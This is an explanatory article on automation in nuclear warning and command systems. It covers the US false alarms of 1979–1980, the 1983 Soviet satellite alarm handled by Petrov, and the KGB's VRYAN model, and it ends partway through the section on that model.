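# Automation in Nuclear Operations: Reliability Gains, Accidents and False Alarms

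## How nuclear warning and command work

Automation in nuclear operations is the use of machines for work that people once did in detecting an attack, assessing it and sending orders to nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network that combined radar tracks of approaching bombers and directed fighters and missiles against them. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) treats it as an early example of what then counted as artificial intelligence. As missiles cut the time an attack would take to reach its targets from hours to minutes, the United States gave computers more of the work.

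Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, computers, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders. American NC3 comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It is the example used here because it has the fullest public record.

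### From a hot plume to a warning

American satellites detect missile launches worldwide by the infrared glow of burning rocket motors, which the system compares with recordings of earlier launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the most detailed public account of what happens next. Satellites report a launch almost at once. Coastal radars detect missiles from submarines within minutes, and north-facing radars detect intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly from land bases on another continent, several minutes after that. The equipment has changed since 1980, but the system still uses both satellites and radars.

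Sunlight, the aurora and events on the ground can all resemble a missile's plume, so someone has to decide how close a resemblance should trigger an alarm. If the software scores each hot spot on its likeness to a missile, real launches mostly score high and reflections mostly score low, but the ranges overlap because a faint missile can look less like a launch than a bright reflection does. A low alarm threshold catches the faint missile along with many reflections, while a high one excludes the reflections but may also exclude the missile. A warning of attack when there is none is called a false alarm, or false positive, and a real attack that the system fails to report is called a missed attack, or false negative. With the same sensors and software, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the system needs better information, so that the scores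 of missiles and reflections overlap less.

Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem. By their count, American officers held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, about three every two weeks, on top of 1,544 routine ones. The warning system behind these conferences was set to miss nothing. Because real attacks are so rare, even a very accurate system will produce alarms that are nearly all false.

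The right setting for a warning system depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute obtained a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters that runs American nuclear forces. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) reports that, under the instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but never reduced to zero. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders put speed first and accept more false reports, which may send soldiers to shelter unnecessarily. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning to be "unambiguous", a standard that Hayes thinks real information seldom meets. The two kinds of warning share satellites and ground stations, so an error in one can affect the other. Operators in the regional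 network must normally take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis a site commander may reduce that to one.

### Why two kinds of sensor

The United States handles ambiguous warning data by looking for the same missile with two physically different kinds of sensor, an approach officially called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, and radars track solid objects in flight. A reflection that looks like a plume to a satellite won't show up on radar, and orbiting debris that a radar mistakes for a warhead has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. Because the two kinds of sensor mostly make different mistakes, agreement between them is much stronger evidence than two reports from the same kind.

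Confirmation takes time, because radar detects a missile minutes after a satellite does. It also protects only against errors that the two sensors do not share. If both streams of data run through one computer or circuit, a fault there can corrupt both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or corrupts several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The warning system in use in 1980 partly guarded against this. Data on submarine-launched missiles went straight from the satellites and coastal radars to four command posts, which also received a processed version from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, so officers could compare the two. Data from all other warning sensors reached the other posts only through NORAD.

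Coverage also has gaps. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, a sensor system is rated green, the top rating, if it covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area.

### Officers, conferences and the President

Once a report looks like more than noise, people take over from the machines to judge it. In a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the NORAD command director calls the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command centre opens a conference line. Senators Hart and Goldwater describe three stages of conference. A missile display conference joins the duty officers of the command posts, and NORAD's commander ends it by judging whether a threat exists. If one may exist, a threat assessment conference brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the forces take first steps to protect themselves. The third stage, a missile attack conference,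 adds the President, but none had ever been held when the senators wrote.

An episode from March 1980 illustrates the middle stage. The Soviet Union fired missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The sensors worked, but the predicted impact area for one missile wrongly included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified records, officers convened a threat assessment conference and closed it five minutes later, after establishing that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka. By then, the President's airborne command post had started to move down the runway.

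If the threat had still seemed credible, the President would have decided what to do next. Only the President can authorise American nuclear use, and he needs nobody's agreement. In the procedure described by the Congressional Research Service, military leaders brief the President by conference call on the attack and the options. An aide stays nearby with the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. To order a strike, the President proves his identity with codes from a card and gives the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, which directs the forces to carry it out.

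In practice, emergency conferences often failed to reach key advisers in time during roughly a decade of exercises and real missile launches by North Korea and others, according to Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Sometimes no adviser joined, leaving only the President and the head of STRATCOM on the line.

### How many minutes

An ICBM from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. If the President wants to fire before the warheads land, every step from warning to launch has to fit within the flight time.

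The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, calculates the time available before a launch by subtracting the time launch procedures take from the attacking missile's flight time. These procedures take about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones, so a 30-minute flight leaves 28 or 18 minutes for detection, assessment, briefing and decision. The President would have under ten of those minutes, according to analysts' estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, also said the President would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles, The Japan Times (2017) reported. For an attack from a submarine, the Initiative's method leaves 13 minutes for all the steps before an ICBM launch.

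None of these figures was measured in a real attack, and the periods they cover do not all end at the same point. A 1975 RAND report, included in a National Security Archive collection (2019), put a Minuteman ICBM's arrival at high altitude at about seven minutes after the President's decision. If the missile has to be well clear of its silo before the enemy warhead arrives, two minutes is too short an allowance, and less time is left for everything before the launch.

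### Launching early or waiting

The ten-minute figure matters only to a leader who wants to launch on warning, which means firing in response to warning data before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive. A leader who launches on warning has only sensor reports as evidence, while one who waits also has the nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else.

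A country may want to launch its ICBMs before enemy warheads land because the enemy knows where the silos are, and because the first warheads may also destroy the command posts that any launch order must pass through. By 1968 a Strategic Air Command history was describing "a fire on warning doctrine" as the best military answer to a possible Soviet submarine strike on the silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations wrote such options into the war plan.

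The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) objects that keeping missiles on high alert raises the chance of a mistaken launch, and points to past false warnings. Nobody can recall an ICBM after launch. Defenders answer that the President doesn't have to launch on warning. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no rule requires it, that American forces can withstand a first attack, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Some analysts add that no president would read ambiguous data in quiet times as an all-out attack. That is plausible, but it is less reassuring about a crisis, when an attack would already seem likely and the same data would look more convincing.

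A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, allows a leader to wait. The United States relies mainly on submarines at sea for this capability, and also on bombers that can leave their bases early. Second-strike capability is the main support of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. If neither side can disarm the other, neither gains much by hurrying. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects on theoretical grounds that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with automation to save time. He says that evidence on how militaries will use artificial intelligence in this area is still scarce.

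### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never detonate or be launched otherwise. The Pentagon includes both demands in its description of NC3, which it says exists to ensure authorised use and to guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use and against theft.

Steps that serve one demand often weaken the other. A missile that can launch within minutes is harder to destroy in its silo, which serves "always". But Blair (2007) argued that keeping thousands of weapons ready to launch on a short sequence of computer signals is inherently risky, and proposed "de-alerting" them so that a launch would take much longer to prepare. This would serve "never", but the missiles might be unusable in a surprise attack. Codes and extra signatures involve a similar trade-off, because each additional person who must act makes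 a rogue launch harder but can also cause a genuine order to fail under attack. Delegating launch authority to local commanders allows them to respond if the capital is lost, but it increases the number of people who could start a war.

*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) describes the dispute over alert levels as reflecting a tension between the risk of deliberate nuclear use and the risk of mistaken use. Readiness is supposed to deter deliberate attack. McDonnell and colleagues also count a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons as a risk, alongside accidental and unauthorised use, though it gets much less public attention.

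The two demands do not always conflict. A submarine that an enemy cannot find makes retaliation more certain without requiring a quick decision. A bomber can take off on an uncertain warning and turn back if the warning proves false.

### Four tasks for a machine

Automation can enter the sequence at four places, and arguments about "AI in nuclear command" go wrong when they run these together.

Detection turns raw signals into a report that something has launched. Assessment and advice means judging what the report shows, how large the attack is and which responses are available; software that summarises the situation or proposes options is called decision support. The decision to launch comes next, and transmission then carries the order to the crews and confirms that it is genuine. Official American doctrine divides the work slightly differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command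 and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions, of which situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction follow the sequence above. The other two, planning and maintaining the forces, go on all the time.

A machine can do any of these tasks using fixed rules or machine learning. With fixed rules, a programmer writes down what the machine should do in each case. STRATCOM's network, for example, sends each sensor report over both a fast line that an attack could cut and a slower one built to survive; when the fast copy has arrived, the software discards the slow one. Anyone can read and check that rule, but a rule can fail in cases its author did not foresee. Machine learning instead builds a program by fitting it to examples. Engineers might label thousands of infrared recordings "launch" or "no launch" and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. The model may then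 separate plumes from reflections better than any rule a person could write, but nobody has written down the criterion it uses, and its quality depends on the examples. Horowitz points out that no large collection of data on nuclear attacks exists, so developers would have to train such a model on simulations.

Much fixed-rule automation has been in place since the 1960s. Computers combine data from several warning sensors. Once a human activated the American Emergency Action Message system, it sent out the launch order automatically. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that workshop participants agreed that AI is already part of early warning. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, sees no evidence that any state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control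 and communications (NC3). These accounts seem to conflict because the workshop counted old rule-based programs as AI, while Shanahan evidently has newer methods in mind.

The same participants saw little risk in maintenance, where people have time to check the results, and more in planning, targeting and advice to leaders. They also considered early warning a low-stakes use, at least when rule-based software merges the data streams. That judgment is open to doubt, because the President has ten minutes to decide and depends heavily on information from the warning system.

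The usual argument for more automation is that it gives leaders more time to decide. McDonnell and colleagues distinguish two ways to gain that time. Earlier warning lets leaders start deliberating sooner, and faster transmission of orders lets them finish later. Neither requires a machine to make a choice. Some of the workshop's participants feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict.

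Automating the launch decision itself would differ from automating earlier stages, because no later stage could catch an error. But even when a person makes that decision, they can have little reliable information to base it on. Shanahan worries most that leaders will have false confidence in the information they receive. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, would be hardest to resist in the few minutes a president has to decide.

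## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD's computers sent out false reports of a Soviet missile attack on 9 November 1979 and again on 3 and 6 June 1980. Each time, the satellites and radars worked normally and had detected nothing. The errors arose in the machines that processed sensor data and sent the results to other command posts. A Senate report, a congressional audit and memoranda that officials wrote within days together document the alarms almost minute by minute.

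### How common false alarms were

Officers were used to alarms that proved harmless. Hart and Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, counted 2,159 routine missile display conferences in the first half of 1980, more than in all of 1979. A conference was routine if it dealt with something other than a threatening or ambiguous launch, or if operators had moved or reset a sensor and expected odd readings. Another 69 conferences in those six months were about detections that might threaten North America, nearly as many as in all of 1979. The senators gave no reason for the increase.

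Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, the second of the three stages. Two of them began with real objects. One followed the Soviet training launches of March 1980. The other came on 3 October 1979, when a West Coast radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined that call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that one radar out of three was reporting "with high confidence" that a submarine's missile would land off Oregon. The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, concerned missiles that existed only in computer data.

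NORAD spokesmen told the senators that random faults in computers or communications might send out false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Such faults had reached senior officers before. According to Odom's *Daily Report Item*, a computer mistake in June 1978 at a radar that detects missiles late in their flight set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference, the third of that year. An attack seemed very unlikely from the start, because other sensors should have reported it earlier.

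### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass attack. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. More than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Carter, which accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The attack didn't look false to NORAD's staff at first, because someone had written the data to simulate a real one.

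The Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without the President or the defence secretary. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the ICBMs, also received some sensor data directly. Within a minute they noticed that it did not match the picture from NORAD. The satellites were working and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines. Brown told Carter that the conference had taken under six minutes to judge the attack false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says the test data flowed into the live system for three minutes.

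Engineers were using a simulated Soviet attack to test new software on NORAD's computers when the simulation crossed into the regular warning display. How it crossed remains unknown. NORAD's commander wrote four months later that he could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had erred, and he later acknowledged that nobody had managed to reproduce the failure. The usual explanation, that a technician loaded the wrong tape, is a distortion according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Pentagon told reporters something like it at the time, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats it.

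NORAD had seen the danger of running tests on its live warning computers. It had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

Brown's account also conflicts with a popular claim, made by Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association, that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert that day. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had a reason to play the incident down, but he was writing in secret to a president who could easily have checked his account.

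Moscow learned of the alarm from the press. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had known of it while it was happening. The White House suspected that the letter was propaganda, and Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it the start of a campaign and wanted a sharp reply. Washington sent one, though Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had a point. Shulman wrote that false alerts were not rare and that officials' complacency in handling them disturbed him.

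### The changing numbers of June 1980

The June alarms originated in test messages that NORAD sent continuously to other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A minicomputer called a multiplexer assembled them. When a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer failed, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different parts of the message and for different command posts.

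The fault first showed itself on 28 May, when 2,020 missiles appeared on SAC's display for six seconds and vanished before anyone acted.

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, displays at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers saw no missiles. Within two minutes SAC had still sent its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's screens showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display, blank until then, showed 200 missiles from submarines, and the duty officer there opened a missile display conference. Soon afterwards the display showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

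A threat assessment conference followed, and *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that accounts of the episode differ on some points. Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), says that the duty officer upgraded the conference after the ICBMs appeared and asked NORAD for a judgment. Hart and Goldwater write that all the command posts were already convinced the data were wrong, and that the duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In either case, the conference set off further precautions. The President's airborne command post taxied into position near Washington but did not take off. The Pacific Command's equivalent took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference closed 32 minutes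 after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Officers had recognised the error long before that, after two to three minutes according to Brown's *False Missile Alerts* (1980). The sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts did not change as they would in a real attack, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own screens showed no attack throughout because their data bypassed the faulty multiplexer. This made NORAD sure that nothing was happening, but also meant its officers could not see what the other posts were seeing.

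NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault, which recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, staff at the alternate Pentagon command post in Maryland saw 2,020, and SAC's crews again went to their aircraft and started engines. NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the data, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The airborne command post didn't move. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, confirms that officers did not escalate the matter to a threat assessment conference, although the 1981 congressional audit lists it as one.

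The best-known story about these alarms also probably dates from June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed an exercise tape, and the Archive dated the call to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the time of night, and the faulty chip produced numbers like 2,200. However, the chip could not have produced 250, and the tape was part of the 1979 alarm. Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, may have combined two events.

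The Pentagon's fact sheet on the incident does not support press reports that missile crews went to a higher state of alert on 3 June or that submarine crews were told of the warning.

### What the repairs could prevent

After November 1979 the Pentagon forbade anyone to connect a test computer to the main system without warning everybody concerned. It also funded a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, a working equivalent of the system in the mountain. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), put the cost at $16 million. The centre had no connection to the live displays, so test data couldn't reach them from there. It offered no protection against a component breaking in the live system, as one did in June 1980.

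After the fault on 3 June, engineers changed the software so that it would recognise the error and stop the message, but the false numbers went out again on 6 June. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which bypassed the multiplexer.

The lasting repairs changed how NORAD sent and checked its messages. NORAD stopped testing its lines with blank attack reports and used ordinary test messages instead. These had no space for a number of missiles, so a stray 2 could no longer turn a line test into a false attack warning. Programs now compared what entered the message system with what left it. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a digit has changed on the way, the two codes will almost certainly differ. NORAD also gained its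 first display of outgoing messages.

A check of this kind detects whether a message has changed since the sender calculated the code, but not whether the original message was true. The simulated attack of November 1979 would have passed the check, because the computers would have calculated a valid code for the false data. A sensor report that misidentified a rocket body as a missile would also pass.

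SAC also changed the orders for its duty officer, who had been required to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack, with no room for judgment. Under the new orders, in most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's report with the data coming directly from the sensors. This repair covered the widest range of faults, because it would work against any error that arose between the sensors and SAC. The comparison took a little time, however, and Hart and Goldwater thought it necessary to move the bombers very early.

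Engineers may not have understood the fault as well as the story of the 46-cent chip suggests. Contractors tested the chip and ruled out tarnish, and one analysis concluded that the chip was to blame. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. GAO instead blamed the lack of software checks on outgoing warning messages. Any part may eventually fail, but the designers had allowed a single failure in a communications device to look like a nuclear attack.

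### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow at the time, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The technologies are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step quickly sets off the next and leaves little time to think. In such a system, small faults will sometimes combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the structure of the system, even if it is rare.

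Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, adding a second component that takes over or gives a warning when the first one fails. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both will fail together only one time in ten thousand. Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), doubt that real backups are this independent. A backup is one more part that can break and interact with the rest. It can hide a fault, because the system keeps working after something has failed, and people who know it is there may check less carefully. Some safety devices even cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a precaution broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

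Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited generous redundancy, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which people on the spot may act and everyone learns from mistakes.

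Officials interpreted the NORAD alarms similarly. Brown told Carter in November 1979 that the system corrected errors before they could cascade, and Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980 because people had caught the machines' errors. A later opinion piece in Warrior Maven, a defence website, calls talk of a near miss greatly exaggerated and relies on the senators' finding that no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

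Perrow and Sagan better explain how the alarms began. The messages that carried the false attack in June existed only to show that the lines were working, so a safety measure carried the failure. The simulated attack of November entered the live warning system during work on a computer system that NORAD was installing to make its warnings more reliable. That new system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to GAO, and eight contractors had worked on it under four Air Force offices. The search for the June fault then produced another alarm. The Pacific Command's aircraft provide a small example of tight coupling, since they took off because a conference was in progress, although NORAD had already given the conference its answer.

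The coupling was loose where it mattered most, though, because a warning on a screen could not launch a missile automatically. Someone had to call a conference, NORAD had to give its judgment, and the President would have had to decide. People had doubts at every stage they reached. SAC started bomber engines because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy, and it could shut them down again. Redundancy also helped, as its defenders claim it does, because SAC and the Pentagon had some sensor data of their own and could reject NORAD's picture. That data did not include the northern radars' readings, so SAC could not check for itself when 2,020 ICBMs were reported as detections by those radars. But the satellites should have detected those launches too, and they showed none.

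The crews' share of the credit is harder to judge. The June data were almost absurd, with numbers that kept changing and missiles that appeared to land without having flown. The November data were realistic, and NORAD's staff did not immediately recognize them as false. In both cases the decisive evidence was that the sensors had detected no missiles. Sagan points out that this evidence would have been missing if a real launch had happened at the same time. He thinks that during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers, or done something worse. Such a coincidence is plausible, since the launches of March 1980 had triggered a separate conference less than three months before the chip failed.

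A run of good outcomes can't settle the matter either. If every threat assessment conference carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, which is far too pessimistic, four in a row would still end safely about two times in three. The record does rule out the idea that a false warning leads straight to war, but it provides little evidence about the rare combinations of events that the opposing argument depends on.

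Hart and Goldwater raised the reverse problem. They noticed that "an air of confusion" remained after the posts had recognised the June data as false, while people looked for the cause. The senators wondered whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack just after receiving erroneous data. Brown shared the worry and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. By then he was much less reassured than in November. He called the position very serious and said the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though not in the people.

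Sagan also accuses defence officials of refusing to learn, because they blamed cheap chips and careless individuals for faults in the organisation. The evidence is mixed. NORAD did get its test centre, though only after the alarm that the centre would have prevented, and the new message format removed a whole class of error. The Archive sees the fact that no fighters took off in June 1980 as another lesson learned, but that may only be because NORAD's screens showed no attack. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers and that the central command post was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply. In the testimony, GAO was harsher than the senators, telling Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

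Even well-trained American crews could not control how Soviet officers would interpret bombers starting their engines. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert might trigger a Soviet one and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. In 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated an American attack.

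## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the VRYAN computer model

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles, and the computer that analysed its signals gave the report its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that the report was wrong. He lacked the evidence that had let American officers reject the alarms of 1979 and 1980, when their satellites and radars had detected nothing. Around the same time, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a computer model called VRYAN to estimate when the United States might be strong enough to attack. Some of the officers who gathered information for the model did not believe in the threat, but they still sent the evidence that their superiors in Moscow asked for.

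### Sunlight over Montana

For years the Soviet Union relied on radars around its borders, which can detect a warhead only after it rises above the horizon. They gave leaders at most 15 minutes of warning. A satellite that detected the launch itself could double that warning time. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, write that the Soviet Union had brought such a system, called Oko, into its strategic command only in 1983.

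Oko's satellites, like the American ones, detected the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, and the system could calculate a missile's path by tracking its plume, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *US-K and US-KMO constellations*. Reflected sunlight was again a problem, so the designers had each satellite view the missile fields from the side, at a grazing angle. The long stretch of air along that line of sight absorbed much of the reflected light, while a rocket soon climbed above most of the atmosphere.

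Cosmos 1382, one of nine satellites that took turns on watch, was on duty on the night of the alarm. It was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, lay directly between it and the sun. Forden and colleagues think there were scattered clouds high above the base. Light from high clouds passes through less air on its way to the satellite, so the atmosphere absorbed less of it. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but in this alignment, which could occur near the autumn equinox, they could reflect it towards the satellite like mirrors. As one cloud after another caught the light, the system reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five. RFE/RL reported that a computer program that should have filtered out reflections failed to do so.

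This explanation is a reconstruction offered as a guess, but the later repairs are consistent with it. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. The system could then view the American missile fields from two very different angles, at least one of which would be free of such reflections at any moment.

### Petrov's reasons for doubt

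Petrov's centre had to validate satellite warnings before passing them on. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls staring at a red screen that read "launch" while the siren howled. After the later alerts, the computers changed the word to "missile strike". No rule limited how long he could take to think. About 120 technicians and officers had jumped up and were looking towards his command post, according to the Sun Journal.

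He doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected an American attack to begin with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he thought the military had rushed into service. Finally, Physics Today reports, the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

Petrov could not use all of these reasons straight away. The radars could detect an ICBM only during the second half of its half-hour flight, so for the first 15 minutes they would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The number of missiles was available at once, but it was evidence of a false alarm only if the United States planned to open with a massive attack, as Petrov expected. If the United States had instead fired a few missiles at the Soviet leadership, the first reports might have looked much like the false alarm. Podvig (2002), in *History and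 the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches.

Petrov reported to his commanders that the alarm was false, although he was far from certain. "I was only 50/50," he said in an interview in the Los Angeles Times article *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He told TIME that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war.

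### What his report could set in motion

Many accounts treat this decision as all that prevented war. The BBC describes a Soviet retaliatory strike as almost certain in the climate of 1983, and Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian strategic nuclear forces, 2022), Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has no doubt that Petrov made a good decision under stress but doesn't think it averted a war.

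Petrov did not control whether the alarm went further. According to Podvig, once the computer classified a signal as a launch, it automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, especially if there was more than one missile. Above Petrov's centre were the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only the top leaders could decide to act. Forden and colleagues also think the warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests its officers were calling him for more information.

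Podvig's larger objection is that the popular story assumes a Soviet policy of launching on warning. In his account, the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. A warning could at most have led the General Staff and the political leaders to issue a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate. The missiles would have stayed in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was also preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but that too would have required some explosions first.

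American intelligence believed the Soviet Union could move faster. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, reported in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that some Soviet crews had launched silo-based missiles within three minutes of the order in exercises. It added that in most simulations of an American first strike, the missiles left their silos before the warheads arrived. But those crews were expecting the order, so the exercises show how fast the missiles could leave in a crisis and little about whether leaders would have fired on the evidence of one satellite. The Board also believed that only the top leaders could release the codes that unlocked the missiles. By either account, Petrov could not have launched anything, and a mistaken confirmation from him would have had to pass several more levels of command.

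Petrov's report still mattered. Podvig is certain that somebody would have recognised the alarm as false, but he says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack. Even the preliminary command could have been dangerous, because American officers might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire and readied their own. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was probably the only person who could authorise nuclear use immediately, and his kidneys failed that month.

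Petrov believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. His superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over paperwork, according to RFE/RL. Sagan made a similar complaint about American officials after the NORAD alarms. The Soviet defence minister also had what Podvig calls a "stern conversation" with the head of the system's design team.

### The VRYAN score

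The VRYAN computer model, whose name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", was supposed to identify the conditions in which the United States might choose to attack, giving warning long before Oko would detect missiles in flight. The Board described the model in its 1990 report, which the US government released in 2015 with many passages removed. The report's sources included Oleg Gordievsky, a defector who had been second in command of the KGB's London station.

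The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100, and the program's experts assigned meanings to several levels of Soviet power on that scale.

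| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

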